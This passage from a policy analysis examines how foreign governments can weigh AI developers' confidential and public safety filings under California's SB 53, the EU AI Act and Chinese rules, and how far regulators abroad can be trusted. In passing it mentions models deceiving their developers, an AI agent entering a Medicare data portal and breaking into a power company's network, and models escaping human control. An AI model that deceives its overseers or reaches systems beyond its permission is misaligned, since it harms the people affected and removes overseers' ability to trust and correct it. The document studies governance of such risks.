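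The summaries of internal-use risk have even fewer readers. A large developer must send them to California's office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The Act doesn't name anyone the office may forward the summaries to, not even the federal government. These are the only documents SB 53 requires that deal specifically with the results of risk assessments on a developer's unreleased models, so a foreign official is least likely to see the filing that could tell her most about those models.

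However, these confidentiality rules bind the state office, not the developer. Nothing in SB 53 stops Anthropic or OpenAI from sending the UK government a copy of a summary it has already filed in California, though federal law might. Such a copy would have some advantages of both voluntary and mandated disclosure, because the developer would be choosing to share it and SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would apply to its contents. Sending it would also take little effort. A refusal would be weak evidence of a problem, because a careful company's lawyers might also object, but the official loses nothing by asking.

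### California's first annual report

From 2027 the public will get some information about incidents. The first annual report is due to the Legislature on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing. The report must contain "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents the office has reviewed. The Attorney General must produce a similar report about whistleblowers. Both reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security.

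Suppose the first report lists three incidents in which models deceived their developers. The official wouldn't know whether they happened at one company or three. She should become more worried about the industry, but she would have no reason to change how she ranks the companies in it. If only a handful of companies are large enough to be likely sources, the office may merge categories to stop readers from guessing the company, and she would then learn even less from the report.

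A report of no incidents would also be hard to interpret. Developers might have had none, failed to notice them, or had near-misses that fell outside SB 53's narrow definition. Some might have reported to the federal government instead. The Act lets California's office accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict, even if it doesn't require developers to report to California. A developer that declared it was using this option would comply with SB 53 by following the federal rule. Federal officials would then learn of its incidents sooner, but California's annual report might not count them.

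Other jurisdictions have little experience to show how useful such reports are. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

### Files in Brussels and Beijing

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office receives a signatory's full safety framework and model report. The public gets summaries only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so it may get nothing for some models.

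Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to protect the information they receive. Its fifth paragraph, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, and the other country must have concluded a confidentiality arrangement "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality". The paragraph doesn't require the developer's consent, so a foreign regulator with such an arrangement could in principle read a filing that the developer doesn't want it to see.

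But Article 78(5) only permits these arrangements, which doesn't mean any country has one covering AI filings. The official should ask the Commission whether Britain does. An agreement made for another purpose might not be enough. For example, the EU and Britain have an agreement on protecting classified information, but a company's model report will usually be a commercial secret rather than a classified document.

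Britain may also lack a suitable recipient. Article 78(5) refers to "regulatory authorities", but the AI Security Institute tests models and has no power to regulate their developers. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Until Parliament creates a regulator for advanced AI, the Commission could argue that no British body qualifies for this kind of exchange, though ministers could try to persuade it that an existing regulator does.

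A foreign government might succeed sooner if it asked only for warnings. Under Article 78(4), the confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". That phrase probably refers mainly to cooperation within the EU, but the Commission could still warn Britain about a dangerous flaw in a model without handing over the developer's file.

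In China, the Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of the generative AI services it has accepted, with details such as the service's name, company and filing number. The algorithm registry adds a short description that the company wrote for the public. The security self-assessment, test questions and blocked keywords stay with the regulator. China's 2023 Interim Measures require officials involved in assessments to keep trade secrets and state secrets confidential, and set out no procedure for giving filings to foreign regulators. Since the tests mostly concern prohibited content, a foreign official may not be missing much about severe risk, but she can't check this without seeing the filings.

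| Document | Who receives it first | Who else may receive it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework and transparency report | The public | Anyone | The document, with any redactions |
| SB 53 incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services | The Legislature, Governor, federal government and state agencies | Anonymized totals from 2027 |
| SB 53 whistleblower report to the state | The Attorney General | The same bodies | Separate anonymized totals from 2027 |
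| SB 53 internal-use summary | Office staff with a need to know | Nobody named in the Act | Nothing |
| Framework and model report under the EU Code | The AI Office | Foreign regulators with a confidentiality arrangement | Summaries where necessary |
| Chinese generative AI service filing | The internet regulator | No foreign recipient named in the Interim Measures | A registry entry |

### Candour and checking

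There is a good case for keeping some filings confidential. Suppose a developer finds that one kind of prompt defeats its model's biological safeguards in three attempts out of ten. Publishing the prompt would let attackers use it, but publishing only that the developer "identified and addressed weaknesses" would tell readers almost nothing. The developer can instead tell a regulator in confidence what the prompt is, how often it succeeds and when it expects to have a fix, and the regulator can check later whether the fix worked.

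The AI Act doesn't distinguish clearly enough between publishing information and giving it to a regulator in confidence, according to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025). Publication can lead to reverse engineering and competitive harm, whereas confidential disclosure lets only specific authorities see sensitive material, and the law strictly limits what they can do with it. This distinction also supports Britain's case for access, because a British regulator bound by a confidentiality agreement is much more like the AI Office than like the public. A developer's objections to publishing a file are therefore weaker when applied to sharing it with that regulator.

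Confidentiality also means that fewer people might catch a mistake or a lie. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because both the framework and the safety report were public. It couldn't have done the same with a confidential internal-use summary. Competitors, academic researchers and the developer's own customers can't check a confidential filing for contradictions. Confidentiality lets a frank developer say more, but it also makes misleading easier, because only a few officials read the filing and they may not have the staff or expertise to question it.

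A frank filing that the official never sees gives her no evidence on its own. A public report with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise her belief that a developer is careful from 50% to 67%. A confidential filing with a ratio of 6 would raise the regulator's belief from 50% to 86% and leave hers at 50%. The filing helps her only if the regulator acts on it, for instance by making the developer fix something, or tells her its conclusions.

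### How a regulator could vouch for a filing

A regulator can tell other governments something about a filing without releasing it. The AI Office could compare a developer's public summary with the full model report and state that the summary omits no important bad result. It could also answer a fixed set of yes-or-no questions for every developer, such as whether an outside laboratory tested the model before release and whether any result crossed the developer's own threshold. The answers would reveal few trade secrets, and using the same questions for every developer would stop the regulator or the company from choosing only the flattering ones.

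A cryptographic hash could reveal later changes to the file. The developer would run the complete document through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and publish the string on the day it files. Changing even one word of the document would produce a different string. If a court or foreign regulator obtained the file three years later, it could repeat the calculation to confirm that the file was the original, though not that its contents were true. SB 53 already requires developers to keep redacted information for five years, but gives outsiders no way to check that it is unaltered.

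The official should give a regulator's assurance more weight the more carefully she thinks the regulator checked. Suppose a careful regulator vouches for 90% of sound filings and 10% of unsound ones, while a careless regulator vouches for everything. She initially thinks a filing is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If she is certain the regulator is careful, its assurance raises her belief that the filing is sound to 90%. If she thinks there is an 80% chance it is careful, her belief rises to 77%. At 50%, it rises to only 63%, less than the 67% she would get from the fairly weak public report in the earlier example.

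When a regulator vouches for a filing, a foreign government therefore has to judge the regulator instead of the developer, including whether the regulator is independent of its own government. Vouching may still help, because a government deals with the same few regulators for years, while models are replaced within months. Britain could also learn how reliable the AI Office's vouching is from cases where a filing it vouched for turned out to be wrong.

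### Getting information directly from foreign developers

The EU doesn't depend on California or the US federal government for information about American models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell in Europe, so the AI Act makes them directly accountable to the EU. If California's office forwarded nothing, the AI Office would still have its own filings and could ask its own questions. Requiring disclosure from companies that sell in its market lets a foreign government bypass the home state's decision about what to share, which is the step it controls least.

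A foreign regulator's power to demand information or model access doesn't override the laws of the developer's home state. In June 2026, when the US government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the EU's AI Office didn't yet have its enforcement powers. If it had been able to demand access to the models that month, and had done so, Anthropic might have had to choose between breaking American and European law. A demand for a written report would probably have created less of a conflict, though the US government could restrict technical information as well.

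A developer can also avoid a host-market mandate by staying out of the market. Suppose writing model reports and answering a regulator's questions costs a company €30 million a year. The company would accept this to keep a market that earned it €400 million, but it would leave a country that earned it €10 million. This suggests that few states could impose a demanding regime of their own. A smaller state could lower the cost by requiring only a copy of what the developer had already given Brussels. If the copy and a few follow-up questions cost €1 million, even the €10 million market would be worth keeping.

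Britain, Japan and India could probably each do this, since the leading developers would be reluctant to lose any of them as a market. South Korea already does part of it under its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must assess and manage safety risks and submit the results to a ministry, and larger foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so a foreign company's main reason to comply is to stay on good terms with the Korean government.

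The leading American developers mostly don't offer their chatbots in China, so Beijing can't demand disclosures by threatening to exclude them from its large market. It has to rely on their public documents, its own intelligence and whatever Washington says. Chinese developers are more exposed to foreign mandates. Any that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has duties under the AI Act. California's SB 53 could also apply to a Chinese company that passed the computing and revenue thresholds, because its text isn't limited to models deployed in the state. However, California would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

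A government can also ask for information as a customer. Britain's health service could refuse to buy a model unless the developer supplied its full model report in confidence. This needs no new law, and the developer could refuse without losing its other British customers. The government would get information only about products it wanted to buy, which are unlikely to include a developer's best internal model.

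### The American and Chinese incident channel

A government that can't compel a foreign developer to disclose information can ask the developer's home government instead. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two sides planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

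Neither announcement explained when a government should use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports no further details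 about the incident channel.

Each government can share only what it knows through the channel. A report filed under SB 53 could reach Washington weeks late, or not at all. If Bessent wants to alert Beijing within hours, the US government will need developers to tell it directly, either voluntarily or under a federal rule that requires faster reporting. China's government would similarly need its companies to report accidents involving models they use only internally, because its filing rules for public services don't cover them.

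A message sent through the channel also has to be believable. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network, and Washington says it was an accident. Beijing would expect to hear the same thing after a deliberate attack, so the message alone would be little evidence. It would be more convincing if Washington attached the developer's incident report from the previous day and logs that Chinese engineers could compare with their own. SB 53 allows California to give that report to the federal government, and a company that fabricated one would risk a penalty. Beijing might suspect that the US government had helped write the report, but forging the logs as well would be harder.

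In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue, more regular than an emergency line. The two countries would develop shared definitions of risks and incidents and routinely exchange information about them and about each country's domestic governance. Their precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Routine exchanges would also give each government a record to check. If Beijing had reported minor incidents honestly, Washington would have more reason to believe its account of a serious one.

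A proposal titled *Incident reporting* argues that mistrust between the two countries makes such a system most feasible if reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, with national AI institutes passing on the reports. This would probably produce more reports than a treaty requiring them, which neither side would sign. But either government could leave out its most embarrassing incidents, and the other wouldn't know whether a lack of reports meant that nothing had happened.

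The talks also need participants who understand the filings. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends avoiding that mismatch this time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize action. A diplomat who received a developer's test results through the channel would need such an agency to say whether they were alarming.

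### Safety institutes and the Manchester Compact

Britain isn't part of the American and Chinese channel, so the official may hear of an incident later than the Chinese government does. She can turn to the network of AI safety institutes, which the United States, Britain, the EU and seven other governments launched in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a founding member. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint exercises, which helps their staff interpret one another's results. But membership doesn't oblige the EU's AI Office to show Britain a model report or override SB 53's restrictions on internal-use summaries. The institutes can share a developer's test results most easily when the developer agrees, so the network mainly spreads voluntary disclosures among governments.

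On November 30, 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain will promote during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the Compact calls for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The G20's members include the United States, China and the EU, so the Compact could in theory connect all three regimes.

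If each country agreed only to collect incident reports from its own developers, the Compact could produce twenty confidential archives like California's. Australia learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare data portal in June, and a duty to report to an American office wouldn't have guaranteed Australia earlier notice. A more useful text would require a government that receives a report to notify, within a fixed number of days, any country whose people or systems were affected. It could let the government remove trade secrets first.

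Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, says that the British effort needs the support of the United States and China. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global AI regulation in November, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Washington might object less to a duty to notify affected countries than to global regulation, because the duty would bind governments and needn't impose anything new on American companies. But Washington would still have to tell foreign governments, including rivals, about American companies' accidents.

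Governments often share confidential information in exchange for something similar. The AI Office has model reports and California has incident reports, but Britain will have few mandated filings to trade because it has decided to seek an international agreement before passing its own disclosure law. It can mainly offer the AI Security Institute's own test results, which depend on developers' cooperation, as Anthropic showed in September when it decided to leave the institute out of its pre-release testing.

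## When another state's regulator can be believed

Even a public report is credible partly because an authority could punish the company for lying in it. An official in London who reads a transparency report under SB 53 is relying on California's Attorney General. If the AI Office vouches for a confidential filing, she is relying on the European Commission. She has to judge whether those authorities would act against a powerful company when their own governments would rather they didn't. Officials in Beijing have to make the same judgement about American regulators, and they start with less trust.

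### A company's filing as the state's message

If a developer volunteers a safety report, readers will usually treat it as the company's own account. When the law requires the report, the state chooses the questions and decides whether to punish a false answer. An ally may find the state's involvement reassuring, but a rival may suspect that the state is using the company to send its own message.

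Suppose an American developer reports under SB 53 that its newest model can't break into well-defended networks without human help. The US government would like Beijing to believe this even if it were false, because a rival that feels safe is less likely to spend heavily on catching up. A Chinese analyst might wonder whether a federal agency had asked the company to understate the result, or had asked California not to look into it. There is no public evidence that either has happened. But the analyst can't rule out either one by reading the report, since an honest company would have written the same sentence.

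The state's involvement can also make the report more credible. If Washington relied on the report in talks and it turned out to be false, Beijing would discount the next American assurance as well. A government that expects to negotiate for decades therefore has a reason to police its companies' statements. It has less reason if it thinks one more advance in AI would make its rival's opinion unimportant, the situation that worries Patell and Guest.

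### What makes a regulator credible abroad

A credible regulator must be able to hurt a national champion, meaning a company the government depends on for growth, prestige or military strength. Legal powers alone are not enough, because a regulator may never use them if a minister can dismiss its head or cut its budget during a case.

Courts that can overrule the government can keep a case going after ministers have lost interest in it, and they give a company some protection if officials press it to publish something untrue. Journalists and protected insiders can make evidence of a lie public, which makes the lie harder for a regulator to ignore. A regulator's record of punishing domestic companies is the easiest sign for a foreigner to check.

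Such a record takes time to build. Suppose a regulator that is willing to penalise national champions does so in 20% of years, while an unwilling one does so in 2%, perhaps for show. A single penalty then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the official's belief that the regulator is willing from 50% to 91%. A year without a penalty lowers it only to 45%, and five such years lower it to 27%. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, so the absence of a penalty under it is weak evidence about the Attorney General's willingness.

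An official assessing another state's regulator should also look at what any company it punished had done. Some regulators punish companies that defy the government and overlook companies whose lies suit it.

### How doubt weakens the deterrent

In the earlier example, with the EU's maximum fine of €300 million, a mandated reassurance was as informative as voluntary publication if the chance of punishment was about 10.4%. That figure holds only if politics never stops a case. If r is the probability that the regulator pursues a case when its government would prefer it not to, the expected fine becomes p × q × r × F. The table changes only r and keeps the other made-up figures.

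| Chance that the regulator would go ahead (r) | Expected fine | Careless developers that still give the reassurance | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31 million | 34% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 80% | €25 million | 45% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 50% | €16 million | 62% | 1.5 | 59% |
| 20% | €6 million | 79% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 0% | €0 | 90% | 1.0 | 50% |

After reading the same document, an official in London who put r at 80% would be 67% confident in the developer, while one in Beijing who put r at 20% would be only 53% confident. Neither would have made a logical error, and more detail in the document might not bring their estimates closer together.

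Whether a developer lies depends on its own estimate of r, which a foreign reader can only guess. A company whose executives often meet ministers probably knows better than the reader whether a case against it would go ahead. The probability also depends on what the lie is about. An American regulator might readily punish a false claim about children's safety but hesitate to punish a developer for understating a hacking ability that the armed forces were using.

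### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators had relied on one another for decades by the time the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Repeating every test in every country would have been expensive, so regulators abroad accepted most of the FAA's findings on American aircraft. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 on board. Soon afterwards, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board.

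China's aviation regulator grounded the MAX the next day. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, did so on March 12. The same day, the FAA said its review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. It then grounded the MAX on March 13, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data.

A two-day delay doesn't prove bias, since a regulator that waits for data may just be careful. China may also have had other motives, since it was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner. But Chinese airlines had nearly a hundred MAX aircraft, so grounding them was costly for China too.

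The stronger evidence against the FAA came later. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames "grossly insufficient oversight" and describes the cause as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to police. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight among the five main factors, along with a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation". The FAA had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees, who were supposed to act for the agency while Boeing paid them.

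Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The committee's staff took this as evidence that the regulations themselves were flawed. A foreign government could face the same difficulty with SB 53, which lets developers set their own thresholds.

Much of this reached foreign governments because other American institutions could expose the FAA. The committee collected roughly 600,000 pages from Boeing, airlines, the FAA and other sources, and many whistleblowers came forward. That is a good argument for trusting countries with strong legislatures and protections for whistleblowers. But the investigation took 18 months and began only after 346 people had died, and an official who has to decide this month whether to rely on a regulator can't wait for an inquiry like that.

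EASA responded by doing its own checks. About 20 of its experts worked on the MAX for about 20 months. It set four conditions for the aircraft's return: an adequate understanding of both accidents, EASA's approval of Boeing's design changes, its own extended review, and proper training for pilots. Its executive director, Patrick Ky, said in Business Traveler USA's *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe’s Skies* the agency had run its own flight tests and simulator sessions and worked independently of Boeing and the FAA.

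EASA cleared the 737 MAX in January 2021, only about two months after the FAA published its final approval. That doesn't look like an attempt to keep Boeing out, which an American sceptic might suspect because Europe is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor. In EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), Ky also promised to keep monitoring the aircraft in service. China's regulator didn't approve Boeing's changes until December 2021.

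One serious failure led foreign regulators to stop relying on the FAA's word about this aircraft, and reviewing it themselves was slow and expensive. The same approach would be harder with AI because developers replace their models within months, so a 20-month review would probably finish after the model had become obsolete.

### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

In the second case, the United States was the one that refused to rely on another country's oversight. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. But Chinese authorities obstructed its inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly by invoking state-secrets laws, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022).

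Chinese regulators supervised these auditors, and the board could have accepted the regulators' assurances. Instead, that December, PCAOB (2021) formally determined that it could not inspect or investigate the firms completely. Fifteen of them had recently signed audit reports for 191 public companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion. Under a 2020 law, the companies would lose the right to trade on American markets if the obstruction lasted three consecutive years, which Congress later cut to two.

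In August 2022 the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. According to PCAOB (2022), the agreement had to meet three criteria. The board's staff had to be able to choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities. The staff also had to be able to see complete audit papers and keep what they needed, and to question anyone involved in the audits.

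The board then tested the agreement. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks and chose audits of kinds China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned enterprises. It requested two large document transfers partly to see whether they would arrive on time, and they did. On December 15, 2022, it withdrew its finding of obstruction.

These are the board's own accounts, and it had an interest in showing that its pressure had worked. Beijing may also have limited what the inspectors could reach in future, since five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced in August that they would leave the New York exchange. But the board's results don't look staged. In 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it inspected: four out of four at KPMG Huazhen and three out of four at PwC in Hong Kong. It said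 this was consistent with first inspections elsewhere. So the audits had problems that investors couldn't have confirmed before, though not necessarily worse ones than in other countries.

Research on other countries suggests that such access changes how auditors behave. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors that the board could inspect with auditors that it could not, because some governments prohibited American inspections. The auditors it could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also appeared to manipulate their earnings less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before the inspections began.

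Lamoreaux found the benefit in places with and without a local audit regulator. If that carries over to AI, a foreign inspector could improve disclosures even where the home state has an active regulator. The result is an association, and governments that block inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect audits. There was no earlier gap between the two groups, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

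Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that weren't listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the board. Audit quality improved after an auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection, even though the board wasn't responsible for protecting these companies' investors. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after the inspection regime began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

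### An inspector that may have lost its independence

The PCAOB's history since then suggests that a regulator's independence may not last. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the board's members under the second Trump administration, cut the board's budget and required it to reduce its staff.

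The board's findings against the four largest American audit firms then fell sharply. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. If the earlier trend had continued, the overall rate in 2025 would have been between 14% and 17%. The author calculates the chance that the latest fall was due to random variation as about 1 in 14,000.

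The firms may have become much better at auditing, or someone may have removed findings from the draft reports. The author suspects the second but calls the inference speculative, because the law keeps the review process confidential. In 2025 the board published a staff study explaining a smaller improvement, but in 2026 it published none. Foreign officials will face the same problem with AI. If the AI Office reports half as many violations in 2028 as in 2027, then before concluding that developers have become more careful, they will need to know whether the office's leadership or budget changed.

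### China's regulator and the party

The Cyberspace Administration of China operates as one institution with the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It is under party direction by design, and it can hurt a national champion. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the regulator ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). California has never imposed anything comparable under SB 53.

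But Didi had reportedly gone ahead with the listing despite the regulator's concerns. Its punishment is strong evidence that a Chinese company can't safely defy the party, but poor evidence that the regulator would punish a falsehood that helped the party, such as understating a model's value in cyberattacks. The regulator also faces little outside pressure to punish such falsehoods. The party leads China's courts, censors control the press, and an engineer who gave a suppressed test result to a foreign journalist could face prosecution under the state-secrets laws.

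Outsiders can't judge the testers either. Some of the Chinese lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 said that the regulator had outsourced its model tests to third-party agencies, but Bit Wise couldn't find out which ones. The lawyers also said that the regulator stays in contact with developers after a model's launch. That supervision may be thorough, but nobody outside China can see what the regulator finds.

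A foreign government should therefore treat a Chinese filing as a joint statement by the company and the state, and ask what the state would want readers to believe. Beijing has good reason to want accurate information about a model that might escape human control, because such a model would threaten the party too. So the regulator may well receive honest reports if it asks for them, but it is much less certain that the regulator would pass bad news on to a rival.

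### California against Washington

Californians elect their Attorney General, so the president can't dismiss him or order him to drop a case. His lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in relies on other laws, but it is some evidence that he would act against a leading American developer. But he also has to think about voters in a state whose economy depends heavily on technology companies, and few of those voters would care about a statement that misled only foreigners.

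The federal government has been trying to override state AI laws since 2025. CSIS recounts that Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on them that year. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules and reviewing whether those rules interfered with the work of the federal communications regulator. According to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, the December 2025 order that created the litigation task force also required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. The same month, the White House recommended a light federal law that would replace existing and future state ones.

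The disagreement was still unresolved in the autumn. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes AI executives meeting President Trump in late September to endorse industry self-regulation while Governor Newsom was deciding which of the state legislature's latest AI bills to sign.

Because of this conflict, a Chinese analyst can reasonably treat SB 53 reports as independent of federal foreign policy, at least where they contain no redactions for national security. If the White House were using the reports to send misleading messages abroad, it would have little reason to try to abolish the duty to publish them.

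The conflict also weakens the deterrent. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 5% chance of being punished for a false statement, after a two-year case. If it also sees a 40% chance that Congress will override SB 53 and end pending cases before its case concludes, the chance of punishment falls to 3%. A foreign reader should allow for this even while the law remains in force, because a developer's expectations about the law partly determine what it writes today.

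### An unpublished federal framework

The federal government could, in principle, make more authoritative statements about American models than California can. By June 2026 its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, according to CSIS. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access. The White House finalised the framework in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the text.

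In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, sued for the framework's text on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for the group, Allen (2026) also complains that the administration hasn't identified the participating companies or the framework's legal basis.

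The administration then declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page framework dated July 31. The government withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents. Bot Mutiny is an obscure site, but it bases its account on the government's letter and index.

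Some secrecy about tests is reasonable, since a detailed list could help a developer train its model to pass them. But a foreign official can't give much weight to an American approval if she doesn't know what standard the model had to meet or whether the government could have refused it.

Conner's question about foreign governments matters a lot to the official in London. When Anthropic left Britain's AI Security Institute out of its testing of Mythos 5.1 in September, she might have assumed the company chose to stay silent and become a little more suspicious of it. But if the framework prohibits such sharing, Anthropic had no choice, and leaving the institute out was not evidence about the model. No public evidence shows that the framework does prohibit it, but while the text stays secret, she can't be sure which disclosures by American developers are voluntary.

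Critics also doubt that the administration applies its powers neutrally. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June order continues a preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary rulemaking. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that the June action against Anthropic had more to do with a feud over military uses of Claude than with any danger from the models.

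All of these are opinions, and outsiders can't easily establish the administration's motives. But a foreign government doesn't need to know those motives to decide how much weight to give a review. If a company's relations with the White House might affect whether its model passes, either result is weaker evidence of how safe the model is.

The lawsuit counts in favour of the American system. Because Protect Democracy could sue, the government had to list what it was withholding, and foreign governments now know that the framework exists, how long it is and the date on it. A judge may still order the government to release more. Nobody in China could realistically force the Cyberspace Administration to do the same.

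### The European Commission under trade pressure

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission also negotiates trade agreements for the EU, so the institution that might fine OpenAI also has to protect European carmakers from American tariffs. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American companies.

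The Commission's record under this pressure is mixed but mostly encouraging. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, after reportedly delaying the decision for several days because its trade commissioner was concerned about the timing. Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation. The episode suggests that trade pressure is more likely to delay a large case than to end it. The official should worry more about cases that the Commission never opens, because she can't see them.

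The EU's courts are a real check on the Commission. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €997 million fine against the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had made procedural errors. A company that thinks the Commission has punished it for political reasons can appeal to judges who have ruled against the Commission before. The courts can do much less about a case that the Commission quietly drops.

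Most of the leading developers that the AI Office supervises are American. Unusually, it has no national champion to protect when it investigates OpenAI or Google, so the official can give its statements about them more weight than she would give to Washington's. She should be more careful with its statements about Mistral, the French developer, because France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models during the 2023 negotiations on the AI Act, partly to protect European companies. American and Chinese officials may also suspect that the Commission is harder on foreign developers than on European ones. A penalty against Mistral would reduce both doubts.

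### The case for executive control

A government with strong control over its companies has some advantages over an independent regulator as a source for foreign readers. When China's Cyberspace Administration requires a filing before launch, a company that wants to reach the public can't spend years challenging the requirement in court. A foreign government can therefore be fairly sure that the major public services have filed, even if it doubts what the filings contain. In the United States, a developer could argue that a state disclosure law violates its right to free speech or burdens trade between states, and a court might suspend the law while it decided the case.

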